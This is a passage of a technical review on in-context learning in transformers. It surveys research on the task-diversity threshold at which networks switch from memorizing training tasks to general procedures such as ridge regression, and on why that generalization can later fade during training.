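In Bayesian inference, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the smallest value of nℓ + λ log n, where n is the number of samples, ℓ is the solution's loss and λ measures its complexity. A simple solution with a higher loss can be preferred at first, but a more complex one with a lower loss replaces it as n grows. If the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its λ is 100 lower, the switch comes at about 117,000 samples. The penalty λ log n grows slowly with the data, unlike the penalty in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, which does not change during training.

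This theory led Carroll and colleagues to expect three patterns in line fitting. With few tasks, the list has lower loss and lower complexity than ridge regression, so training should go straight to the list. With an intermediate number, training should approach ridge regression and then turn towards the list. With many tasks, the list is much more complex and only slightly more accurate, so training should reach ridge regression and stay there.

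In experiments on two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights, networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended up in between. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at around the number of tasks where networks began to approach ridge regression and then move away from it.

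The estimated λ of the memorizing networks stopped rising above 32 tasks, which is not what we would expect if their lists grew steadily. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may only partly approximate the memorizing predictor. If so, the complexity of a real network's list need not rise by a fixed amount with each task.

The explanation is also qualitative. λ depends on the architecture, so Carroll and colleagues could measure it only for trained networks, not for the ideal predictors. Gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference, too. In the Bayesian theory, the list always overtakes ridge regression eventually, but the networks trained on many tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues include limited capacity and too little training among the possible reasons but don't settle on one.

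### Deriving the switch from the data

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the switch without estimating the complexity of any program or network. In its version of the urn problem, each document consists of T words drawn from one of D topics, and each topic is a set of probabilities for K words. A list of topics contains D(K − 1) free numbers, since each topic's probabilities add up to one. The general rule of adding one to each word's count belongs to a family of linear rules with K² parameters, however many topics there are. With a vocabulary of 32 words and 512 topics, the list has 15,872 free numbers and the linear rule has 1,024 parameters.

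A learner that has to estimate d numbers from N documents has an excess loss of about d/(2NT) per word. This follows from the cost of half a logarithm per parameter: if d numbers take (d/2) log N, one more document adds about d/(2N), spread over T words. Two scales follow for the number of training documents:

- The general rule becomes useful once its excess loss, K²/(2NT), is smaller than G, the average amount by which it beats treating all words as equally likely. That takes about K²/(2TG) documents, whatever the number of topics.
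- The list becomes useful when the number of training words exceeds the number of parameters in the list, which takes about DK/T documents.

The general rule therefore comes first when D is much larger than K/(2G), a task diversity threshold with no fitted quantities. Cagnetta and Christensen found that one-layer transformers followed both scales. For example, the networks' losses on the training topics for different numbers of words and topics lay on a common curve when plotted against NT/(DK).

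The result supports the description-length argument in a setting where the parameters are easy to count. It concerns the amount of data rather than the course of training. N is the number of distinct documents, and Cagnetta and Christensen generally took each network's loss at its best point in training. In the work of Wurgaft and colleagues, N is the number of training steps, each with new sequences. Cagnetta and Christensen did not prove that their estimate for the general rule applies to a trained transformer, so the evidence for that part is its match with experiment.

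### Occam's razor within a single context

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) argues that next-token training favours networks that infer simple rules from a single context. The argument uses a compression method called prequential coding, in which a sender transmits data one item at a time and encodes each with a model fitted to the items before it. The total number of bits is the sum of the losses on each next item, which is exactly what next-token training minimizes. This total is small only if the learner predicts well after few examples, which the paper argues favours learners that infer simple models.

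They tested this by training networks of the same design to make predictions for either new items or items already in the context. The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The networks had to compress the context into a short vector before answering, so that they couldn't simply copy from it. With short contexts, networks trained on new items made smaller errors, while the others fitted needlessly complicated curves to the noise. The difference disappeared when contexts were long.

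This kind of Occam's razor does not by itself favour the general procedure over the list. A complete description of the data must include the learner as well as its predictions, and the memorizing predictor has the shortest prequential code on the training tasks because so much information is already in the learner. Elmoznino and colleagues recognize that the learner must itself be simple, and they rely on training across many datasets to stop it from memorizing a single one. But the training loss does not penalize the learner's length, so a preference for the shorter learner must come from something else, such as limited data, the network's capacity or the way gradient descent works.

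Varied training did not guarantee a general enough learner either. Elmoznino and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the game Mastermind. It did worse than both a small network trained on the game and guesses based on how often each answer had appeared in the context.

### More than two candidates

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula divides all the weight between two predictors, so it cannot describe a network that does something else. In their settings, they found that other candidates, such as always predicting the average, explained the transformers' behaviour poorly after the very early part of training. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues compare four predictors, two that use stored chains and two general ones that do not. In each pair, one uses only how often each state occurs in the context, and the other uses the transitions between states. As the number of chains grows, the storing predictor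 that uses only frequencies gets worse, and the general predictor that uses transitions overtakes it on training sequences.

A threshold can therefore depend on which storing predictor the network has learned. If it has learned the less accurate one, the general predictor can be both simpler and more accurate on the training tasks, so accuracy and simplicity need not conflict. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that their model could cover four predictors if it also modelled which statistics the network uses, but they did not test this. A network might also store its tasks imprecisely, or store only some of them. In the illustrative example, halving the precision to 32 bits per task moves the point of equal length from 188 tasks to 375, but reduces accuracy somewhat.

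### Short programs can be hard to learn

Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simple relation between a program's length and its difficulty for a transformer, and they call this assumption a crucial limitation. Some evidence supports such a relation. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses RASP-L, a small programming language based on operations that transformers can perform, and conjectures that transformers tend to learn algorithms with short RASP-L programs. The paper acknowledges that the match is imperfect, since one layer of a transformer can sometimes carry out several lines of code.

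The relation depends on the programming language, however, as parity shows. The parity task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) gives a simple construction for it in RASP, the language on which RASP-L is based, using majority votes and comparisons of position. Transformers learn both operations easily but have difficulty learning the combination. The paper attributes this to sensitivity, because changing any single digit changes the answer and transformers are biased towards functions whose output changes less often. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) likewise concludes that a short RASP program is no reason to expect a transformer to learn the solution easily. The same paper points out that parity has no short program in RASP-L, so parity does not contradict the conjecture about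 that language.

Transformers that learn a task may learn a longer program than necessary. *ALTA* (2024) compared trained transformers with two hand-written programs for parity, one with 7 rules and one with 31. The transformers behaved more like the 31-rule program, which needs fewer layers. For a network with a fixed number of layers, the number of sequential steps may matter more than the length of the program. The general procedures in the urn and regression experiments are short by either standard measure of program size, but a more demanding procedure could be short to write and still need too many steps.

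Rewarding short descriptions directly does not guarantee that training will find them. Shaw and colleagues designed a training objective that combines a network's errors with a measure of its description length. They built by hand a transformer that had a short description, solved an algorithmic task and generalized well. This solution scored well on their objective, but standard training methods failed to find one like it from random starting weights.

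## The threshold measured in linear regression

Arguments from description length explain why a threshold should exist, but they don't show where it is. Raventós and colleagues measured it in 2023 by training transformers on the line-fitting problem with eight coefficients. Their main network switched between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. An exact theory of a much simpler network puts the switch at only eight tasks for a problem of the same size, but the two numbers measure partly different things.

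### The experiment

Each of the M training tasks is a list of eight coefficients, w, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Each input x is a list of eight numbers drawn in the same way. The output is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise. The noise has a variance of 0.25, which is fairly small compared with the average variance of 8 in the rest of the output.

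The network predicted each of the 16 outputs in a sequence from its input and the earlier pairs, so it made the first prediction with no examples and the last with 15. Training minimized the squared error averaged over the 16 predictions.

The main network was a small GPT-2 with eight layers and 128 numbers representing each position in the sequence. The researchers trained it for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in all. With 16,384 tasks, that is about 7,800 sequences per task. They then tested it on new sequences from the M training tasks and on new tasks drawn from the bell curve.

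### The two predictors in formulas

Both reference predictors estimate w from the examples so far and apply the estimate to the next input. The memorizing predictor uses a weighted average of the stored tasks w₁, …, w_M:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, where pᵢ = exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / [exp(−S₁/2σ²) + … + exp(−S_M/2σ²)]

Here Sᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples, and σ² is the noise variance. Before the first example, every task has weight 1/M.

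The generalizing predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table with one row for each example input, y is the list of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero, and without it this would be ordinary least squares. Before the first example, the estimate is zero.

A case with two coefficients is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the stored tasks are (1, 0), which copies the first input number, and (0, 1), which copies the second. The new task is (1, 1), which adds the two numbers. The context pairs the input (1, 0) with the output 1.2 and the input (0, 1) with the output 0.9, and σ² is 0.25.

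- Task (1, 0) predicts 1 and 0, so its total squared error is 0.2² + 0.9² = 0.85.
- Task (0, 1) predicts 0 and 1, so its total is 1.2² + 0.1² = 1.45.
- The exponentials are exp(−1.7) = 0.183 and exp(−2.9) = 0.055, which give weights of 0.77 and 0.23. The memorizing predictor's estimate is therefore (0.77, 0.23).
- For these inputs XᵀX is the identity matrix, so ridge regression simply divides each output by 1.25. Its estimate is (0.96, 0.72).

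If the next input is (1, 1), the correct output without noise is 2. Ridge regression predicts 1.68, and more examples would bring it closer to 2. The memorizing predictor predicts 1 no matter how many examples it is given, because the coefficients in any weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to 1.

### Locating the threshold

With a fixed amount of training, the network's behaviour changed gradually as M increased. Up to about 64 tasks, its error on the training tasks was almost the same as the memorizing predictor's, and it did badly on new tasks. Above 64, its error on both kinds of task moved towards that of ridge regression, with no obvious switching point. Being close to ridge regression doesn't clearly show that the network had stopped memorizing, because the memorizing predictor also gets closer to ridge regression as its list of tasks gets longer.

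Raventós and colleagues therefore examined how the network changed when it had more data for the same tasks. They measured its distance from each predictor as the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions, divided by the number of coefficients. In the worked case, a network that predicted 1.5 would have a squared difference of 0.25 from the memorizing predictor and 0.03 from ridge regression.

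They then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences in each training step. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the extra data moved the network towards the memorizing predictor and, in the upper part of that range, away from ridge regression. Training on more data from the same tasks therefore made the network worse at learning new ones. The effect reversed between 16,384 (2¹⁴) and 32,768 (2¹⁵) tasks, the range given above. Above that range, extra data brought the network closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new tasks.

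Doubling the number of training steps put the threshold in the same place as doubling the batch size, the number of sequences per step. When the researchers halved the batch size and doubled the steps, or the reverse, the trained networks behaved identically. The threshold therefore seems to depend on the number of sequences per task, at least within the range they tried.

They inferred that the gradual change would become a sharp jump if the number of sequences per task grew without limit. More data pushes the network in opposite directions below and above the threshold, so the curve between the two regions has to steepen. They extrapolated this from at most four times the original data for the main network. For a smaller network they went up to eight times, and the threshold did not move.

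The researchers repeated the experiment with coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Ridge regression is no longer the best general predictor for such tasks, so they compared the networks with one trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. The threshold again lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ training tasks, and above it more data improved performance on new tasks. The networks had apparently learned a procedure suited to the whole family of tasks from a finite sample.

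### Dimension, weight decay and size

The threshold depends on the network as well as on the problem. Raventós and colleagues found the following values.

| Network | Coefficients per task | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64 | 8 | Between 2,048 and 4,096 |
| 8 layers, width 128 | 8 | Between 16,384 and 32,768 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 8 | Roughly 16,384 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 16 | Roughly 32,768 |
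| 12 layers, width 256 | 32 | Roughly 65,536 |

The comparison across dimensions kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant and gave the network twice as many examples as coefficients. The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension (the number of coefficients) doubled. But three rough values cannot establish that the growth is linear. If each is known only to within a factor of two, the threshold could grow as slowly as the square root of the dimension or as fast as its 1.5th power.

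All of these rates are slow compared with what the memorizing predictor would need. That predictor can handle a new task only if a stored task lies nearby, and the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. With about a million training tasks, the transformer stayed almost equally close to ridge regression at every dimension tested, while the memorizing predictor fell further behind as the dimension grew. The density of the training tasks therefore can't alone explain the transformer's success on new ones.

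Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. When Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the threshold consistently fell. But past the threshold, networks with more weight decay imitated ridge regression less accurately, so a low threshold does not guarantee good performance on new tasks.

Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the main network wider made no visible difference. The researchers suggest that the small network's capacity limits how much it can store, and that the main network is large enough to avoid this limit. The table is consistent with this, since the largest network has about the same threshold as the main one when tasks have eight coefficients.

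### A lower training loss left unused

Raventós and colleagues started from the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over the tasks in the training data. If so, more data per task should make a network more closely resemble the memorizing predictor, regardless of the number of tasks. Training also favors the memorizing predictor because it has the lowest possible training loss.

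The experiments confirmed this only below the threshold. Above it, the networks settled on predictions with a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor's, and more data moved them closer to ridge regression. They did better on unseen tasks because they didn't fit the training tasks as well as they could have.

Limited precision can be at most part of the explanation. A network that stores thousands of tasks too vaguely to tell them apart might give reasonable answers for tasks in between, but the trained network also outperformed a memorizing predictor whose stored tasks the researchers had blurred by the best possible amount. They suggest instead that training has some implicit regularization, a preference for certain solutions that nobody has added to the loss. Weight decay adds an explicit preference for small weights and moves the threshold in the expected direction, which is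 consistent with this idea.

Wurgaft and colleagues' complexity penalty is a more specific version of the same idea, but it implies that enough training could overcome the preference. They dispute that the threshold is permanent because they found that networks above it keep moving closer to both the memorizing predictor and ridge regression. However, the networks that Carroll and colleagues trained on many tasks never moved away from ridge regression.

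### An exact theory for linear attention

A full transformer is too complicated for an exact calculation of its threshold. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) calculates the threshold exactly for a single layer of linear attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. The linear version omits the softmax, which turns similarities between positions into weights that add up to one.

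After some simplification, this network first makes a rough estimate of the task from ℓ examples with d coefficients:

w₀ = (d/ℓ)(y₁x₁ + … + y_ℓx_ℓ)

In this set-up each input number has variance 1/d, so the estimate w₀ approaches the true task as examples accumulate. The network multiplies w₀ by a learned matrix Γ and applies the result to the new input. It also adds a minor term that depends on the squared outputs. Training can adjust only Γ and the weights for this term, which together have d(d + 1) entries. The prediction is linear in these entries, so a formula gives their best values without gradient descent.

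An example with three coefficients shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose the training tasks are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third coefficient is always zero, so any nonzero value in the third position of w₀ comes from chance in the particular examples, and the best Γ removes it. If the new task is (0, 0, 1), the same Γ removes the whole signal and the network predicts about zero. If (0, 0, 1) had also been a training task, the best Γ would have kept the third position.

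The same applies to random tasks. M tasks span at most M of the d possible directions, and on average a fraction 1 − M/d of a new task lies outside them. Lu and colleagues write κ for M/d, the number of tasks per dimension. They measure generalization by the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks, which is zero for ridge regression because it doesn't use the training tasks at all. When the dimension, the examples per dimension and the amount of training data all become very large, this gap is

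(1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for κ < 1, and 0 for κ > 1

where ρ is the variance of the noise and c is dℓ divided by the number of training sequences. Without noise, the gap is exactly the missing fraction 1 − κ. With 100 coefficients and 60 tasks, for instance, it is 0.4, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. At 100 tasks it disappears. The threshold is therefore the point at which there are as many tasks as coefficients.

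Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with 100 to 140 coefficients matched the formulas. They also show that the sharp transition depends on the limit. With contexts of ordinary length, the gap begins to fall quickly around κ = 1, without a sudden corner, and then shrinks in proportion to 1/κ.

The network needs enough training sequences as well as enough tasks. Γ has about d² entries, and the error on new tasks peaks when the number of sequences is also about d², because the network then has just enough parameters to fit its training data, including the noise. Lu and colleagues found the same kind of peak in small transformers with softmax attention. The number of sequences at the peak grew as a power of the dimension, with an exponent between 1.66 and 2.13 depending on the architecture.

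They also looked for the task threshold in a transformer with two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers, trained on problems with 20, 40 and 80 coefficients. The gap between new and training tasks approached zero at somewhat less than one task per coefficient, so the result is not limited to linear attention.

### Tasks with structure

In Raventós and colleagues' experiments and Lu and colleagues' theory, a task's coefficient vector is equally likely to point in any direction, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions for linear attention. Some coefficients can vary more than others, or always vary together, and these patterns of variation can differ between training and testing.

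The threshold equals the number of independent directions in which the training tasks vary, known as the rank of their distribution. If each task has 80 coefficients but only 40 of them are ever nonzero, the transition comes at 40 training tasks. The threshold doesn't depend on which tasks the network is given after training.

Passing the threshold does not guarantee success on those later tasks. In the example, a network with more than 40 training tasks has learned every direction in which its training tasks vary and none of the others. If new tasks use all 80 coefficients equally and there is little noise, the network fails to predict about half of the variation in their outputs, and more training tasks of the same kind won't help. This theory thus distinguishes between generalizing within the family that supplied the training tasks and generalizing beyond it, which coincide in the original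 experiment.

When the test tasks lie mainly in directions that are weak in training, adding training tasks sometimes increases the theoretical error. When training tasks are few, concentrating them on the strongest directions can give better results than drawing them from the test distribution. Letey and colleagues derived a measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks, which had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors of a two-layer softmax transformer. A simpler version of the measure reached 0.98, so this experiment supports the general idea more than the exact formula.

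### Eight tasks or sixteen thousand

For tasks with eight coefficients, κ = 1 means eight tasks, or one per coefficient. Raventós and colleagues measured a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks per coefficient. Several differences between the studies help explain the gap.

Linear attention cannot store a list of tasks. When each task has eight coefficients, the model has only 72 adjustable numbers, and it cannot compare the context with each stored task in turn. It can retain only the overall pattern of the training tasks, such as which directions they use and how strongly. Once the tasks cover every direction, the model can exploit only small irregularities in that pattern, and these average out as tasks are added. The main transformer of Raventós and colleagues has about 1.6 million weights in its layers, counted by the standard GPT-2 layout. A list of 16,384 tasks contains 131,072 coefficients,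 so memorization remains a realistic alternative up to a much larger number of tasks.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of capacity within a solvable theory. Its tasks apply a fixed curve to a weighted sum of 32 inputs. One network expands the inputs into 559 features before linear attention and has about 312,000 attention weights. The other applies attention to the original inputs, with 1,024 weights, and learns the curve afterwards. With 24 tasks and 1.2 million training sequences, the larger network had lower error on training tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but much higher error on new ones (0.657 against 0.354). Training on more tasks narrowed the gap between training-task and new-task error for both networks. The networks also handle the curve differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

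A model has much less reason to memorize tasks when its context is long. In the limit where Lu and colleagues find a sharp transition, the examples alone are enough to identify the task, so a memorized list of possible tasks adds nothing. The main network of Raventós and colleagues had at most 15 examples in its context for a task with eight coefficients, so a memorized list still helped.

Lu and colleagues also trained their softmax transformer repeatedly on a fixed set of sequences, whereas Raventós and colleagues used fresh ones. For 20 coefficients, the fixed set had 4,000 sequences, or 200 per task at κ = 1, compared with thousands per task near the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. Since more data per task favours the memorized list below the threshold, a network with less data may appear general at a smaller number of tasks. The softmax transformer was also small,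 so its low threshold doesn't show that a larger one trained for longer would switch at the same point.

Finally, the studies define the switch differently. Lu and colleagues test whether the network does better on training tasks than on new ones, while Raventós and colleagues test which way the network moves when it receives more data. The network in the second study began to outperform the memorizing predictor on new tasks when trained on just over 64 tasks, far fewer than it needed before extra data stopped moving it towards that predictor. A threshold based on the gap in error between training and new tasks would probably be lower in that experiment too, although Raventós and colleagues did not calculate one.

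The number of tasks can also mean different things in different studies. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) work out the whole course of training for linear attention, but they give every training sequence its own task. Adding tasks in their model therefore also adds data, whereas Raventós and colleagues varied the two separately.

The theory and the experiment agree best on how the threshold grows. In both, it is roughly proportional to the number of coefficients, and networks generalize with far fewer tasks than the memorizing predictor would need. But the linear theory does not explain why a transformer that could store thousands of tasks stops doing so, because linear attention cannot store them in the first place. Gibson and colleagues found separate thresholds for these two situations in their work on Markov chains, one where memorizing becomes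 slower than forming the general procedure and another where the network runs out of room for more tasks.

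## Which solution training reaches first, and which it keeps

Description length and training loss measure finished solutions, but gradient descent builds a solution in small steps. Memorizing and generalizing often depend on different circuits (groups of weights that together carry out one computation), and one can take much more training to form than the other. Whichever forms first reduces the loss, which leaves less error for the other to correct. A network can therefore end up with a solution that is neither the simplest nor the most accurate, or use one solution for a while and later replace it.

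### A race between two circuits

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) asked whether networks generalize because they run out of room to memorize or because memorizing takes too long. They used a noise-free version of the item-and-label problem that Wurgaft and colleagues later adapted. It had K randomly labelled items, each a list of 63 random numbers, and each context contained 100 of them. To label the final item, the network could either memorize all K labels or copy the label of the matching item in the context. They could test for each solution separately because copying also works for new items, while memorizing also works when the matching item is missing from the context.

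The network had one attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. It memorized when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and copied when there were far more. Close to 10,000, the outcome depended on the random starting weights, and few runs ended up between memorizing and copying.

To explain this, they built a reduced model from two separate parts and added the parts' outputs together. The feed-forward part receives only the final item, so it can only memorize. The attention part has two adjustable numbers: β sets how strongly attention concentrates on the matching item, and w sets how much the labels it reads affect the answer. Early in training these change at the rates

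dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β

where N is the number of items in the context and c₁ is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label. The quantity c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the memorizing part.

c₁ starts at about ½ and falls towards zero as the feed-forward part memorizes the labels. Because c₁ multiplies both rates, memorizing slows the copying circuit's growth even though the two parts share no weights. If the feed-forward part memorizes nearly everything first, the copying circuit never forms. The copying circuit has almost no effect on memorizing until it suddenly starts to work.

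The threshold is the number of items, K, at which memorizing takes as long as copying. The time to copy is proportional to N and depends exponentially on the starting value of β, which is why runs near the threshold differ so much. Nguyen and Reddy measured the time to memorize by training feed-forward networks separately. It grew as about K^0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. These two results imply a threshold proportional to N^1.43. The exponent they measured in the original transformer was 1.41, which strongly supports the explanation because the 0.7 came from networks that could not copy.

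The same measurements rule out a shortage of capacity in this network. If the feed-forward part had run out of capacity, c₁ would have stopped falling before it reached zero. It kept falling for every K that Nguyen and Reddy tried between 500 and 50,000, a range that extends well beyond the threshold of about 10,000. They accept that capacity may matter in other networks.

The reduced model also shows how copying starts. When a context contains more labels of one kind, the missing label is slightly more likely to be of that kind. Reading the labels therefore helps a little even before the network can locate the match. This makes w positive, which makes β grow. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more runs failed to learn to copy.

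### Four phases and two circuits

Gibson and colleagues found evidence of both a speed limit and a storage limit in the same kind of network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains with ten states each. Each chain's transition probabilities were random but stayed fixed throughout training. The networks' predictions passed through up to four phases, which correspond to the four ideal predictors for this problem.

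| Phase | What the network uses from the context | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | How often each state occurs | From those frequencies |
| M₁ | How often each state occurs | From the stored chain that best fits them |
| M₂ | Which states follow which | From the stored chain that best fits them |
| G₂ | Which states follow which | From the transitions observed in the context |

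Every network soon reached G₁. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then moved to M₁ and gradually to M₂. Networks trained on more chains jumped from G₁ to G₂ after an amount of training that didn't depend on K, and those trained on an intermediate number later drifted from G₂ to M₂.

Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. In G₂, the network uses an induction head. The first attention layer adds to each position a record of the state before it. The second layer attends to positions whose recorded state matches the current one and averages the states at those positions. In the sequence A B C A D A B C A, for example, earlier occurrences of A were followed by B, D and B, so the circuit gives B a probability of about two thirds and D about one third.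 The circuit works equally well on new chains because it doesn't need stored ones.

M₂ uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer again supplies the previous state, but a feed-forward layer then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence to form a task vector, a short list of numbers that indicates which chain produced the sequence. The last feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current state to produce that chain's stored transition probabilities.

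An intervention confirmed this interpretation. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain. During training, the task vector also came to contain nearly all the information needed to identify the chain (six bits for 64 chains).

But the same structure can generalize. Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that had a task recognition head but could not form an induction head. With very many chains and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold all the transition probabilities between ten states, it came close to the general predictor. So finding such an averaging circuit doesn't prove that a network has memorized its tasks.

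### The lower threshold: speed

Above the lower threshold, K₁* ≈ 94 chains, the induction head forms before memorization takes hold. Adding chains slows memorization but not the formation of the induction head. Near the threshold, a small early lead decides the outcome, because the circuit that predicts better gets more weight in the output and more of the training signal. In 64 runs with 94 chains, each network either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps.

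Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. When they slowed the learning of attention to the previous state, K₁* roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the last feed-forward layer which chain was in use, K₁* rose about tenfold. The first change is the better test because it affected only the training updates and left the network's capacity the same.

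The induction head is also relevant to the 2019 concern about reachability, which was that gradient descent may never build a procedure whose parts are useless separately. An induction head needs one layer to record the previous state and a later layer to look for matches, and neither step has much value without the other. In a simplified transformer, Gibson and colleagues found two small statistical effects that reward each part on its own. For example, random chains return to the state before the current one slightly more often than chance, so attention to the previous state brings a small immediate benefit. When the researchers removed this effect from the data, attention to the previous state grew in proportion to the square of training time, which is slower at the start than the usual steady growth.

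Training can thus easily reach a procedure with two interdependent parts if each part is slightly useful on its own. Nguyen and Reddy's copying circuit began to form in a similar way. Neither result shows that the same holds for a search procedure, which may need many more parts.

### The upper threshold: storage

Between the two thresholds, generalization appears first, but memorization eventually gives a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of G₂ until the training loss fell below that of the best general predictor, a level that requires some memorization. This time grew roughly as 1/(K₂* − K)², with K₂* at about 7,000. Under this formula, halving the distance between K and 7,000 makes the time about four times as long, and at 7,000 it becomes infinite.

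Gibson and colleagues also estimated what fraction of its training chains each network would eventually memorize. The fraction fell steadily once K passed about 256, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. This agrees fairly well with the other estimate, but both are extrapolations. The loss of a network trained on very many chains keeps falling slowly, so they could not rule out a later switch to M₂.

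The maximum number of chains the smaller network could store grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to about 100 numbers. Removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the task vector into predictions reduced this maximum tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of states hardly changed it. Retrieving a chain's transition probabilities therefore seems to limit storage more than recognizing the chain does.

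### Generalization that later disappears

Researchers observed transient generalization before they could explain it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks that could predict their data either from the context or from stored knowledge. The networks first used the context, then lost the ability to do so while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets. Earlier work had largely assumed that in-context learning would last once it appeared.

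In Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model, the loss of copying depends on weight decay. Once copying works, little error is left to drive memorizing, which slows by a factor of about e^w, where w is an attention parameter. At w = 5, memorizing is about 150 times slower. If the attention part has no weight decay, w keeps growing and copying lasts. Weight decay pulls w down unless the remaining error keeps pushing it up, so copying fades as memorizing slowly removes that error. Their full transformer lost the ability to copy only when they regularized the attention layer more heavily than the feed-forward part.

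Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the two solutions are not always independent. They trained two-layer networks without feed-forward layers on pictures of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence had two labelled pictures and then a third to classify, from the same class as one of the first two. The networks first copied the label of the matching picture. Later they used stored links between classes and labels, but only to choose between the two labels in the context. They did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context, so the final solution was still partly in-context learning.

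Both solutions used nearly the same second layer, and the change took place in the first layer. Putting the second layer from the end of training into networks saved earlier hardly changed their behaviour, provided they had completed the first phase of training. The shared layer also helped copying develop. Networks trained on data that they could solve only by copying learned very slowly, but they learned quickly when given a finished second layer from a network that had ended up using stored labels.

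The order of training still mattered. Once a network had fully learned to use stored labels, switching it to data that also allowed copying did not make copying appear. The matching picture was normally a different drawing of the same character, which made copying less reliable than looking up a stored label. When the two drawings were identical, copying persisted in both the small networks and the 12-layer ones. This supports the idea that a solution that forms quickly will last if the slower one is no more accurate.

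Turnbull and Simon explain transience in line fitting without assuming separate circuits for generalizing and memorizing. When the context is long, ridge regression makes nearly the same prediction as linear attention, which takes the sum of each example's input times its output as a rough estimate and applies it to the new input. This prediction is a polynomial of degree three in the numbers the network receives. The memorizing predictor contains nearly the same calculation, plus higher-degree terms that pull the estimate towards a training task. Kernel machines learn lower-degree terms first, so on this account they come close to the general solution partway through learning the memorizing one.

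The higher terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as whether their coefficients are skewed or have heavier tails than a bell curve. Turnbull and Simon tested this in 12-layer transformers with 256 training tasks. With ordinary random tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and then began to memorize. When the researchers reduced the tasks' measure of heavy tails to 30% of its usual value, memorization started later. When they reduced it to zero, the networks kept generalizing throughout training, so the number of tasks alone doesn't determine whether generalization lasts.

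These results show that transience can occur without separate circuits, but transformers may still have them. Gibson and colleagues found different circuits for the two solutions, although for a different problem. Error on new tasks can also rise without a stored list. Bai and Huang's linear attention model cannot hold such a list, yet its error on new tasks rose during training with 10 training sequences. With 100, the error fell steadily.

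### Does generalization last above the threshold?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that it does. Below their threshold, networks approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. For a small network trained on up to about 1,000 tasks, the time of closest approach roughly doubled each time the number of tasks quadrupled. With more tasks, this pattern no longer held. The network was still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps, although it should have turned back by then if the earlier trend had continued.

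Raventós and colleagues also compared the weights of these networks with those of networks trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. Networks trained on many tasks lay in the same low-loss region as the unlimited-task networks, while high-loss barriers separated the unlimited-task networks from those trained on fewer than about 8,000 tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they trained for a limited time and reduced the learning rate towards the end. The lower learning rate could itself have prevented a late return to memorizing.

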